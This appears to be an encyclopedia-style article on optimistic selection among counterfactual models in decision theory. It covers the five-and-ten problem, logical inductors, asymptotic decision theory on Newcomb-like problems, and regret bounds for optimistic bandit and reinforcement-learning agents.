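# Optimistic selection among counterfactual models: is it reasonable to act on the most favourable model the evidence allows?

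## Why an agent can have several models of what it did not do

Optimistic selection is a proposed rule in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. It applies when an agent has several models that make the same predictions about what happens when it behaves as it does, but different predictions about what would happen if it behaved otherwise. The rule tells the agent to discard every model that the evidence rules out, then act on whichever remaining model predicts the highest payoff. The most exact version is part of asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from 2016 to 2018. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes ADT as a possible candidate for conceptual progress and says that basic questions about its performance remain unsettled.

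An agent sees only the results of what it did and has to infer what would have happened if it had acted differently. Acting on the most favourable model the evidence allows responds to this gap in what the agent can learn, though it is sometimes wishful thinking.

### Why observation leaves a gap

To choose between options, an agent needs some estimate of what each would bring. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the standard picture as maximising a function f(a), which gives the payoff of each action a. This picture fits a person playing a video game, because the player is outside the game and the game is a function from button presses to images on a screen. An agent that is part of its own environment has no such function to consult. It takes only one action, and which action it takes is itself a fact about the environment.

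*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduces the difficulty with the case where it is clearest, a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will select exactly one action, so any claim about what "would happen" under the others is about situations that never arise.

People usually judge an action they didn't take by analogy with a similar past case. Someone might think the other road would have been slow today because it was slow when they took it last week. That works if last week resembled today in the ways that matter, but their reason for taking the other road then may itself be a relevant difference. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes an inferior action and takes the best one only when cosmic rays hit its circuits. Whenever it takes the best action, its hardware is damaged and it would pay a good deal to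 be reset. The best action therefore looks bad, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

*Optimal Decision Rules* (2022) studies a version of this problem in econometrics, where a decision maker picks a policy whose payoffs depend on a parameter that the data may only narrow to a set of values. Estimating from a finite sample creates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows, but the ambiguity about where in the set the parameter lies would remain even with unlimited data. An agent faces the same kind of ambiguity about options it never takes.

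### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but it is surprisingly hard to specify an agent that reasons about its own behaviour and reliably makes that choice.

Demski and Garrabrant give a version with proofs. The agent knows its own source code and that of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose there is a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything. So if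 the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent's theory can prove this conditional. Löb's theorem says that whenever a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The sentence therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

Working with probabilities instead of proofs does not help the agent much if it uses ordinary probability theory, which requires certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows. The output of the agent's own program is such a consequence. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a substitute called a logical inductor, a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. The probabilities work like market prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. A procedure qualifies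 as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. They prove that such procedures exist. A logical inductor therefore assigns a probability of about 10% to a late digit of π being a 7, unless some quick method predicts the digit.

Only two properties of logical inductors matter for what follows:

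- **Calibration.** Among statements priced near 80%, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that the proportion of true ones settles down as the list grows.
- **Equal prices for provably equal quantities.** If the underlying theory proves two quantities equal on every day, the gap between their expected values goes to zero.

Both are long-run properties, with poor bounds on how long the run has to be.

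In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent of this kind facing the five-and-ten problem. On day n the agent's action Aₙ is 5 or 10 and its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so taking 5 is worth 0.5 and taking 10 is worth 1. The agent takes 5 if the conditional expectation E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is higher than E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and otherwise takes 10. Garrabrant shows that a logical inductor exists with which this agent settles on 5 forever.

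The construction gives one trader most of the money in the market. Every day this trader buys contracts that keep the expectation for 5 at about 0.5 and the expectation for 10 at about 0, so the agent takes 5. The contracts conditional on 5 turn out to be accurate. The contracts conditional on 10 are void because the agent did not take 10, and the trader gets the stake back. The trader has lost nothing and does the same the next day.

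A calibrated market can be so wrong about something so simple because a conditional expectation is a ratio, and here both the numerator and the denominator go to zero. A logical inductor's guarantees limit the absolute error in a price. If the market gives a one in a million chance to the agent taking 10, an error of one in a million in the numerator is enough to turn a correct value of 1 into 0.

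Garrabrant claims only that some logical inductor behaves this way, and the rich trader is a worst-case assumption. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat points out that this instance can be fixed by requiring the inductor to respect the rules of propositional logic and to give probability 1 to anything already proved. The agent can prove that taking 10 is worth 1, so the trader could not maintain its price. Eisenstat thinks the example illustrates a harder class of problems, in which the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. An agent that never takes 10 has no experience of what taking it leads to.

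The obvious remedy is epsilon-exploration, which makes the agent take any action whose probability, according to the inductor, has fallen below a small number ε. The bets on 10 are then sometimes settled, the trader loses money, and the agent eventually takes 10 on all but a fraction ε of days. Garrabrant objects that an agent exploring at that rate will, if it faces many decisions, sooner or later take a disastrous action while exploring.

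### Two models with one record

A *counterfactual model* is a function that takes a strategy and returns the payoff the agent would get by following it. The ADT literature calls it an embedder. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* explains it as a decision problem in functional form, where the agent plugs in each of its strategies and follows the one with the highest expected payoff.

Take an agent that has always picked the $5 bill, and give it two such models.

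| | Payoff for taking $5 | Payoff for taking $10 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $5 | $10 | Take $10 |
| Model B | $5 | $0 | Take $5 |
| The agent's record | $5 every time | No entries | |

Both models match every observation, but they imply opposite actions. As long as an agent follows B, everything it observes will fit both models equally well.

No reader of the table doubts that A is right, because readers see the problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who describes a decision problem, and then considers putting different agents into it, has already divided the world into the agent and everything else. They call this "most of the work". A counterfactual model is a proposal about where to make that division, and in some problems reasonable people make it differently.

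### Newcomb's problem, and two readings of "if I did this"

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

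In evidential decision theory, "if I did this" means "given the news that I do this". Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is very probably there, and the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that it takes both, the expected payoff is $11,000. So, under this theory, the agent should take one box.

In causal decision theory, an agent evaluates an action by what it would bring about. The contents of the box are already settled, so if the chance that it is full is p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The agent should therefore take both. *An argument against some causal decision theories* gives Allan Gibbard and William Harper's definition, in which the agent weights the utility of each outcome by the probability that the outcome *would* obtain if the agent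 took action A. The evidential version differs formally only in using the probability of the outcome *given* A.

Soares and Fallenstein prefer the example of two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the other program cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the causal reasoner defects. Its twin reasons the same way, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got if both had cooperated.

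Both readings correspond to counterfactual models. The evidential model of Newcomb's problem puts the agent's strategy into both the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast, while the causal model puts it only into the agent's choice. An agent that has always taken both boxes, facing a predictor that has never been wrong, has received $1,000 every time. On the evidential model, taking only the opaque box would have brought $1,000,000, but on the causal model it would have brought nothing, since that box was empty. The agent's record fits both models, as in the table.

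An agent does better with the evidential model in Newcomb's problem, but worse with it in a case that Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail. In this case, an agent that trades stocks believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the agent perfectly, sends a letter asking for $100 million if exactly one of two things is true: the scandal is coming, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. On receiving it, an evidential reasoner concludes that paying means no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so it pays. Agents that pay therefore get the letter 99.6% of the time and lose about $100 million on average, while agents that refuse lose $0.6 million on average.

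An agent that pays will not learn from experience that paying doesn't prevent the scandal, because no scandal follows when it gets the letter and pays. Vanessa Kosoy makes this point about a repeated version of the case, with a termite infestation in place of the scandal, in a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). The model "if you pay, there will be no infestation" is false as a causal claim but consistent with everything the agent will ever observe.

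*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the literature on agents that are part of their environment as split between causal and evidential decision theory. Kosoy thinks the split rests on a mistake, because it treats the model as given when a real agent has to learn it. Learning can settle the choice in some versions of Newcomb's problem, depending on how the predictor works. Kosoy makes a stronger claim, that any reinforcement learner facing the problem repeatedly will end up taking one box because that gets it the money. This is too strong. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that a value-based learner, which estimates what each action is worth and acts on the estimates, can only converge to a policy whose actions are optimal given that policy. If the predictor responds directly to the agent's policy, steady one-boxing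 fails this condition, because the box is full and taking both would bring $1,000 more. Later in the same exchange, Kosoy makes roughly this distinction, saying that the agent learns to take one box if the predictor learns from its past choices, but keeps taking two if the predictor reads its source code and ignores those choices.

### Believing a model and trying it out

When learning does not settle which model to use, optimistic selection picks the surviving model with the largest promise, and the agent follows that model's best strategy. The promise of a model m is the highest value of m(s) over all strategies s. The surviving models are those that pass a test called the reality filter, which compares what a model predicts for the agent itself with what the agent gets. For the agent stuck on $5, model A's promise is $10 and model B's is $5, so the agent switches to the $10 bill. The habitual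 two-boxer switches to one box. These answers account for a good part of the rule's appeal.

On another model, C, taking the $10 bill pays $1,000. C fits the record exactly as well as A and B do, and it predicts the largest payoff. The agent surely shouldn't believe C, because nothing in the record favours it over A, and the size of a predicted payoff is no evidence that the prediction is true. But acting on C for a round seems fine. The agent takes the $10 bill, receives $10, and learns that C is false, which it would never have learned by acting on B.

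A defender of optimistic selection can therefore admit that the chosen model is probably false and still recommend acting on it, as a form of exploration. But that defence depends on the trial being worthwhile, which has little to do with how well the model describes the world. If the $10 bill paid nothing, one trial would cost $5, or half a cent per round over a thousand rounds. The agent has no later round in which to use what it learned if the decision comes up only once, or if the trial ends the game, as some trials do.

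An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from trying an action. Garrabrant changes the utility in the five-and-ten problem to (Aₙ + 100·P(Aₙ = 5))/1000, so that the agent gains a little by taking 10 instead of 5, and far more if the inductor expects it to take 5. Always taking 5 would be worth about 0.105 a day, compared with about 0.01 for always taking 10. But the prediction is fixed on any given day, and the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so 10 beats 5 by 0.005 in every experiment. The agent therefore converges to taking 10 and gets about a tenth of what it could have had. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single unpredictable theft might well be profitable, but that is little evidence of how a known thief would fare.

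A good reason to adopt the rule has to be a guarantee about the rewards the agent receives, because the agent could otherwise act on a model whose best policy, in the words of *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, "implies more reward than you can really get". Showing that the agent always acts on the model with the best prospects only restates the rule. The calibration of a logical inductor is not enough either, since bets conditional on an action the agent never takes are void and nobody ever checks them.

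Kosoy's treatment of the termites illustrates such a guarantee, though for a different rule, which judges models by the payoff they guarantee. Suppose the infestation comes with probability p and costs c, whatever the agent does. Kosoy argues that an agent able to learn this model will lose no more than pc per round in the long run, because it can limit its losses to that amount by refusing to pay. With the figures from the blackmail case, pc is $0.6 million. On the false model, paying keeps the termites away, but the agent cannot count on the letter arriving, so the model guarantees nothing better than a loss of c, or $150 million. The evidence never refutes the false model, but that model has no effect on what the agent ends up doing, and the limit of pc on the agent's actual losses still holds.

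## How the rule works: filter the models, then act on the most favourable

ADT applies optimistic selection to an agent that makes one decision in each of an endless series of rounds. It comes from work on logical inductors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), its researchers began applying logical inductors to decision problems in 2016. The first theories of this kind used conditional expectations and occasional exploration. ADT followed late that year, and *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* reformulated it in 2018. The steps below follow the simpler 2018 version.

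### What the agent starts with

The agent has a finite list of counterfactual models and a finite list of strategies. A strategy is a program that outputs an action and can use the inductor's current prices to choose it. The simplest strategies, such as "always take the $10", ignore the prices. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a problem stated in dollars needs rescaling. Models may involve chance and may be very hard to compute exactly, but the inductor can still estimate what they return.

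The agent also needs a sequence of tolerances, δ₁, δ₂, …, which shrink towards zero. Each one sets how closely a model has to match reality on that round, so the test gets stricter over time.

Finally, the agent needs a logical inductor with fast feedback. After every round, the inductor receives an interval containing the agent's payoff. It receives an interval because an exact payoff might have arbitrarily many digits, which would make it hard for traders to settle their bets.

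### One round of the algorithm

On round t, write Eₜ[x] for the inductor's current estimate of a quantity x, and Uₜ for the payoff the agent really gets. Write mₜ(s) for the payoff that model m returns when strategy s goes into it, and mₜ(ADT) for the payoff it returns when the agent's own program goes into it. The agent then does the following:

1. For each model m, it finds the strategy with the highest estimated payoff in that model: best(m) = the s that maximises Eₜ[mₜ(s)].
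2. It applies the reality filter to each model: Rₜ(m) = 1 if |Eₜ[mₜ(ADT)] − Eₜ[Uₜ]| < δₜ, and 0 otherwise.
3. It estimates each model's promise: Vₜ(m) = Eₜ[mₜ(best(m))].
4. It picks the model with the highest value of Rₜ(m) × Vₜ(m), and does whatever best(m) does in that model.

Multiplying by Rₜ(m) sets a rejected model's score to zero, so any surviving model with a positive promise scores higher. If every model fails, all the scores are zero and the formula can't choose between them. The 2018 version softens the filter by making Rₜ(m) fall continuously to 0 as the gap approaches the tolerance.

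The ADT literature calls the first step SADT and the rest DDT. SADT, the strategy step, solves a decision problem that is already in the form of a model. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes it as imitating whichever agent does best on the problem. DDT, the model step, works out what problem the agent is facing. An agent that already had one correct model would need only SADT.

The filter is circular because the models that pass depend on what the agent does, and the agent uses those models to choose its action. The algorithm can still run because it uses only the inductor's estimate of the agent's behaviour, which the inductor can correct later. But the algorithm doesn't guarantee that the agent and the estimate will settle on a good outcome.

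The agent stuck on the $5 bill, with its models A, B and C, shows how the steps fit together.

| | Prediction for an agent taking $5 | Promise | Prediction for an agent taking $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $5 | $10 | $10 |
| Model B | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| Model C | $5 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Reality | $5 | | $10 |

While the agent takes the $5, all three models pass the filter, and the agent acts on C because C has the highest promise. Once the inductor has learned what to expect when the agent takes the $10, C fails the filter by $990 and B fails it by $10. Only A is left, so the agent keeps taking the $10, which is the recommended action under A.

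A rejected model can pass the filter later, because the filter tests a model only against the agent's current behaviour. If the agent somehow went back to the $5 bill, B and C would both pass again, even though the inductor already had evidence that the $10 bill pays $10.

### When a correct model passes, and when a broken promise goes unpunished

The filter would be useless if it rejected correct models, but *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* proves that it needn't. If the agent's payoffs come from running model m on the agent, the gap between Eₜ[mₜ(ADT)] and Eₜ[Uₜ] goes to zero.

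The proof describes a trader who would profit if the inductor repeatedly priced the model's payoff for the agent above the real payoff by at least some amount ε. The trader sells shares in the model's payoff and buys shares in the real one, a small fraction at a time. Both payoffs have the same probability distribution, so over enough rounds the gains and losses on the shares nearly cancel, and the trader keeps at least half of the price difference. No trader can keep profiting this way against a logical inductor, so the price gap has to close.

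The theorem doesn't give the rate at which the gap closes. If the tolerances shrink faster than the inductor learns, the filter could reject a correct model. Anyone building such an agent would have to choose tolerances that shrink slowly enough, without a good bound on how slowly they need to shrink.

When the agent acts on a model and gets less than the model's promise, the model usually becomes less likely to pass the filter next time. For example, C's promise for taking the $10 bill was $1,000. Once the agent was taking that bill, the promise was also C's prediction of what the agent would get, and it was wrong.

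But the filter compares the payoff with the model's prediction for the agent as it actually behaves, not with the promise. The prediction and the promise agree if the agent reliably follows the model's best strategy and the model treats the agent the same way it treats that strategy. Unless both conditions hold, the agent can keep falling short of a promise while the model keeps passing the filter. This possibility underlies the best-known objection to ADT, which involves two agents playing chicken, and motivates later proposals for stricter filters.

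### The 2016 version and its conditions

The original ADT paper had a stronger guarantee than the 2018 version, but only under conditions that few problems meet. Its main theorem for the strategy step was that SADT would, in the long run, do at least as well as every strategy on its list. The theorem required the following:

- Every strategy on the list settles on a single probability distribution over actions.
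- Every model settles on a single payoff when it receives a strategy that settles.
- Every model is continuous. If the expected difference between what two strategies do is small enough, the expected difference between their payoffs is small too.

Continuity is a way of requiring the problem to be fair, meaning that agents who act alike get the same result. It excludes a predictor who rewards one program for an action and punishes another for the same action.

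The convergence conditions exclude much more. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence. A strategy that guesses correctly has to change its answer whenever the bit changes, so it never settles on one. *Improved Writeup* points out that the guarantee didn't cover even this game. A comment on *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* says more generally that ADT can only handle situations where the best strategy makes the same move each time.

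The proof contains a mistake even where the conditions hold. The original agent chose a probability distribution over strategies, using a continuous substitute for picking the maximum. If two strategies were equally good, it mixed them half and half. The proof wrongly relies on this mixture being as good as either strategy alone.

A mixed strategy can be worth less than the average of the strategies it mixes. In a game where the agent wins 1 by making the same move as an opponent who chooses from the same distribution, "always left" and "always right" are each worth 1, because the opponent always makes the same move. An agent that mixes them half and half matches its opponent only half the time, so it gets 0.5.

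The 2018 version drops the continuity and convergence conditions, and the agent picks a single action. An agent that wants to randomise can choose an action such as "consult the random number generator". This treats the generator as part of the environment, where its output may be correlated with other things that affect the payoff. The new version has no theorem to replace the old one.

The versions also seem to differ on exploration. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* groups the original version with theories that rely on epsilon-exploration, while *Improved Writeup* says one advantage of ADT is that it has no exploration steps.

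Neither version handles the counterfactual mugging problem. In the relevant variant, a reliable predictor looks at a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have handed over $100 had the digit been even. If it is even, the predictor asks for the $100. Over many digits, an agent that always pays gets an average of $4,950 per round, while one that always refuses gets nothing. But ADT maximises its estimated payoff for the current round. Once the inductor has determined that the digit is even, paying only loses $100, so the agent refuses.

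*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* proposes average decision theory, which instead chooses the strategy with the best average payoff over all rounds so far. An agent that follows it pays, but that decision depends on which rounds belong to the series. If the series contained only the even digits, paying would lose $100 every time, and the agent would refuse.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

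ADT's main success is on a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's program and see the prediction. In the original form of the problem, the predictor makes up for its weaker computing power with stronger axioms, which let it prove what the agent will do.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), abramdemski adapts the problem to logical inductors. An inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger axioms, so only the difference in computing time matters. On round n, the agent runs its inductor to stage n, while the predictor runs one only to an earlier stage, so the agent can work out the prediction before it acts. The predictor is still reliable in the long run, because if the agent settles on one action, the predictor eventually predicts it every time.

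*Improved Writeup* uses a version with two actions. Let q be the predictor's probability that the agent will take action 1. The agent receives $1,000,000 × q whatever it does, and action 2 adds $1,000. An agent that always takes action 1 ends up with $1,000,000 per round, because q goes to 1, while one that always takes action 2 ends up with $1,000, because q goes to 0.

An agent that learns by rare exploration ends up with the $1,000 for the same reason as the exploring agent in Garrabrant's altered five-and-ten problem. q is no higher on the rounds when it tries action 1 than on other rounds. If q is 0.9, action 1 brings $900,000 on average and action 2 brings $901,000. Action 2 brings $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes it more often and q falls. If the agent eventually takes action 1 on only one round in 10,000, q is about 0.0001 and it earns about $1,100 per round.

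The agent's data are accurate, but according to *Predictable Exploration*, this kind of exploration shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. The agent needs to know what happens when it takes action 1 predictably. It could explore on a schedule that the predictor can foresee, but if its own inductor can also foresee which action is coming, the estimates for the other action may be as bad as those for the $10 bill in the five-and-ten problem. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* also concludes that an agent with epsilon-exploration takes action 2. It proposes a different definition of the counterfactuals to fix this, but a later note at the top warns that the article has major flaws.

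ADT avoids the problem by comparing plug-in values, the payoffs that a model returns when someone inserts a strategy by hand. The exploring agent instead compares conditional values, the payoffs it expects given that it takes each action. In the correct model, the strategy goes into both the agent's choice and the program that the predictor examines, so inserting "always take action 1" returns $1,000,000 and inserting "always take action 2" returns $1,000. The inductor can estimate both numbers without the agent ever trying either strategy, because they are outputs of a known function.

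The strategy step therefore copies "always take action 1". Once the inductor learns this, the correct model's promise rises to $1,000,000. If the model step selects this model, the agent takes action 1 every round and receives the full amount.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* attributes this success to a useful lack of realism. The agent expects that if it copies another agent's strategy, it will get the other agent's reward. A more realistic agent would notice that the predictor's payment is already fixed for this round, take action 2 for the extra $1,000 and end up poorer. The post suggests that any fix that made ADT more realistic would probably also stop it from solving this problem, but it later questions that diagnosis and puts more of the blame on the choice of model.

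Another way to get the right answer, proposed by abramdemski, is for the agent to run its inductor for a short time, choose a policy, and then run the inductor for longer to decide what the policy implies. If the agent chooses at a stage well before the predictor's, the predictor can reproduce the choice and respond to it. The agent does not yet know the prediction when it chooses, so it can see that a policy of taking action 1 would earn more. The method gives up some accuracy, since an inductor that has run only briefly may still have foolish beliefs. The theory also does not specify how early is too early. Abramdemski calls the method "a dirty trick", but also says it achieves what was hoped for from ADT without getting game theory "horribly wrong".

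*Improved Writeup* claims with 90% confidence that the same feature lets ADT win in two related problems. One is XOR blackmail, which has the same structure as the blackmail letter about the scandal. The other is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts the traveller will pay once they reach town.

### A rival model in which the prediction is fixed

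All of this assumes that the agent acts on the correct model. The model step has to pick that model from a list in which others may also pass the filter. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result.

Suppose the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor has two models:

- In the linked model, which is the correct one described above, the prediction changes with the strategy that goes in.
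- In the fixed model, the strategy goes only into the agent's choice, and the prediction stays at its actual value of q.

The fixed model corresponds to the causal reading of Newcomb's problem. It's an obvious candidate for the list because the payment is already settled when the agent acts.

Both models pass the filter, however small the tolerance. If the agent's own program goes into the linked model, the predictor examines that program and assigns it the probability q. If the program goes into the fixed model, the prediction is q by definition. Either way, the model returns $1,000,000 × q, plus $1,000 if the agent takes action 2. The agent receives the same amount in reality, so the gap is zero for both models.

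However, the models have different promises. In the linked model, the best strategy is always to take action 1, with a promise of $1,000,000. In the fixed model, it is always to take action 2, with a promise of $1,000,000 × q + $1,000.

| Predictor's probability of action 1 (q) | Promise of linked model | Promise of fixed model | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Action 1 |
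| 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $501,000 | Action 1 |
| 0.999 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Tie |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Action 2 |

Optimism helps the agent at first. An agent that has always taken action 2 has a q near 0, so the linked model predicts a reward a thousand times larger than the fixed model does. The agent switches to action 1 and q climbs. Once q passes 0.999, the fixed model predicts the larger reward and the agent switches back to action 2.

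In the long run, q cannot stay predictably above or below 0.999. If it stayed above, the agent would take action 2 on all those rounds, and the predictor would be giving over 99.9% probability to something that never happened. If it stayed below, the agent would always take action 1, and the predictor's probability for that action would be too low. Calibration rules out such errors in the long run, even on selected rounds. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), no efficient method can find a bias in the inductor's beliefs on any subsequence where the frequency of true statements converges. So q stays close to 0.999, and if the frequencies converge, the agent takes action 1 on about 99.9% of rounds. *Improved Writeup* uses an argument of the same form for an agent that switches between two models in the game of chicken.

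The agent's average payoff is then:

- from the prediction, 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000;
- from action 2, 0.001 × $1,000 = $1.

The total is $999,001 per round, less than the promised $1,000,000. If its list had contained only the linked model, the agent would have received the full $1,000,000.

The agent loses $999 in a million and still earns about 900 times as much as the exploring agent did, but the loss is small only because the bonus for action 2 is small. In general, if the predictor pays up to M and the bonus is b < M, the two promised payoffs are equal at q = 1 − b/M, and the agent loses b × (1 − b/M) per round compared with always taking action 1. This loss is greatest when the bonus is half of M. With a bonus of $500,000, the agent takes each action half the time and averages $750,000, so the fixed model costs it a quarter of what it could have earned.

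Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs has the same structure. A model that inserts the strategy into both players predicts 2 for cooperating. A model that holds the other player's probability of cooperating fixed at p predicts 2p + 1 for defecting. The predictions are equal at p = 0.5, so each program cooperates half the time and gets 1.5 on average, instead of the 2 it would get if both always cooperated. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* expresses doubt about ADT's optimistic way of learning counterfactuals because ADT doesn't learn the right structure when it plays a copy of itself in this game. The calculation suggests one way this could happen.

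The continuity condition from 2016 would not keep the fixed model off the list, because that model gives the same payoff to any two agents that act alike. Rejecting a model whenever the agent receives less than the model predicts would not help either. On most rounds the agent acts on the linked model, takes action 1 and gets about $999,000, which is $1,000 less than that model predicts. On the occasional rounds when it acts on the fixed model, it takes action 2 and gets about $1,000,000, as the fixed model predicts. This filter would therefore reject the correct model and keep the one that is costing the agent money.

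## The argument that optimism corrects its own mistakes

The main argument for optimistic selection is that the agent's mistakes can't keep causing losses. The agent acts on the model that predicts the highest payoff among those the evidence hasn't ruled out. If that payoff arrives, the agent has lost nothing, because no other remaining model predicted a higher one. If it doesn't arrive, the model was false and the agent rules it out.

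This guarantee concerns the rewards the agent receives, which is what justifying the rule requires. It is easy to prove in simple problems, and learning theorists have extended it to noisy payoffs and to decisions with long-run consequences. All of these results depend on conditions that an agent choosing among counterfactual models may not meet.

### At most N − 1 disappointments

Suppose an agent faces the same decision every round and has N models of it, one of which is true. Each model predicts a definite payoff for each action. Every round, the agent picks the remaining model with the highest predicted payoff and takes the action that has that payoff in the model. It then removes every model that predicted a different payoff for that action from the one it received.

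Let V* be the highest payoff actually available. The agent never removes the true model, so the highest payoff predicted by any remaining model is always at least V*. If the agent receives the payoff its chosen model predicted, it receives exactly V*, since no action yields more. If it receives anything else, it permanently removes the chosen model. Only N − 1 models are false, so the agent can receive less than V* in at most N − 1 rounds.

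*Regret* is the payoff an agent loses relative to a comparison strategy, which here is taking the best action every round. If the agent can lose at most L in any round, its total regret is at most (N − 1) × L, however long it continues, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

Here is an example with three actions and three models, where the green model is true.

| | Payoff for red | Payoff for blue | Payoff for green | Promise |
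|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red model | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Blue model | 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Green model (true) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The agent tries red and gets 3, which removes the red model but not the blue one. It then tries blue and gets 4, which removes the blue model. From then on it takes green and gets 6. Its total regret is 3 + 2 = 5, or 0.05 per round over 100 rounds.

An agent that gave the three models equal weight and took the action with the best average would choose green immediately, because red and blue both average 5.33. Green happens to be the right choice. But all three models predict 6 for green, so the agent would learn nothing from taking it. If the red model were true, this agent would miss out on 4 every round forever, while the optimist would take red from the start.

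The optimist can also hold a false belief forever, but only one that doesn't lower its payoff. If the red model were false only in its payoff for blue, and blue's true payoff were 9, the agent would keep taking red for 10 and never discover the error.

The count of N − 1 depends on removed models staying removed. A model that fails ADT's reality filter can pass again later, so this proof doesn't apply directly to an ADT agent.

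### Noisy payoffs and upper confidence bounds

If payoffs are random, one bad payoff is not enough to refute a model. The standard problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and each arm gives a random payoff with a fixed but unknown mean. Instead of a list of models, the agent keeps a range of plausible means for each arm, and an optimistic agent chooses the arm whose range has the highest upper end. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms are based on this idea. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) traces their origins to work by Agrawal and by Katehakis and Robbins in 1995.

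The score of an arm is:

score = average payoff so far + √(α log n / T)

Here n is the number of rounds, T is how many times the agent has tried the arm, and α sets the width of the range. α can be about 2 when the noise has a variance of 1 and the run is long.

When n = 10,000, an arm that has averaged 0.7 over 1,000 tries scores 0.7 + 0.14 = 0.84, while an arm that has averaged 0.5 over 100 tries scores 0.5 + 0.43 = 0.93. The agent picks the arm with the lower average because it knows less about that arm. Each further try shrinks that arm's bonus, so if its true mean is 0.5, its score soon falls below the other arm's.

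The reward lost to these trials is easy to estimate. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best stops looking attractive once its bonus falls below Δ, which takes about 2 log n / Δ² tries over n rounds. Each try loses Δ in expected reward, so the arm adds about 2 log n / Δ to the regret, which agrees with the rate that Lattimore and Szepesvári give for UCB. With a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, that means about 460 tries and a regret of about 92, or less than 0.01 per round.

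A textbook, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a more general form of the argument for agents that act in a series of episodes. As long as the agent's promises are never below the best value it could really achieve,

regret = Σ (best value − value received) ≤ Σ (promise − value received).

The sum on the right is the agent's total overestimation. In the three-model example it is 7 + 4 = 11, and the regret was 5. So to show that an optimist does well, it is enough to show that its estimates are high enough and that they fall towards what it receives.

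### Optimistic agents in general environments

An agent can recover from mistakes in a bandit problem because today's choice doesn't change tomorrow's options. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) drops that assumption and lets the next observation and reward depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent has a finite list of deterministic models, including the true one, and values a reward i steps away at γⁱ times its size, for some discount factor γ below 1. It picks the model and policy with the highest discounted reward and follows that policy until an observation contradicts the model.

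This agent provably acts optimally from some time onward. The proof must also show that no other model will come to predict more reward than the chosen one partway through the plan. Two models that both fit the history agree on the rewards collected so far. If the other model predicted more reward from this point on, it would also have predicted more at the start, and the agent would have chosen it then.

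They also limit how long the agent can do badly. In the version from 2015, its prospects fall short of the best available by more than ε on at most

(N − 1) × log(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

steps. With ten models, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, that is 9 × 30 = 270 steps. The 30 comes from discounting. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything more than about 30 steps away is worth less than 0.5 in total. If the chosen model's predictions hold for the next 30 steps, the agent can't be losing more than that, so all the bad steps fall within 30 steps before a refutation.

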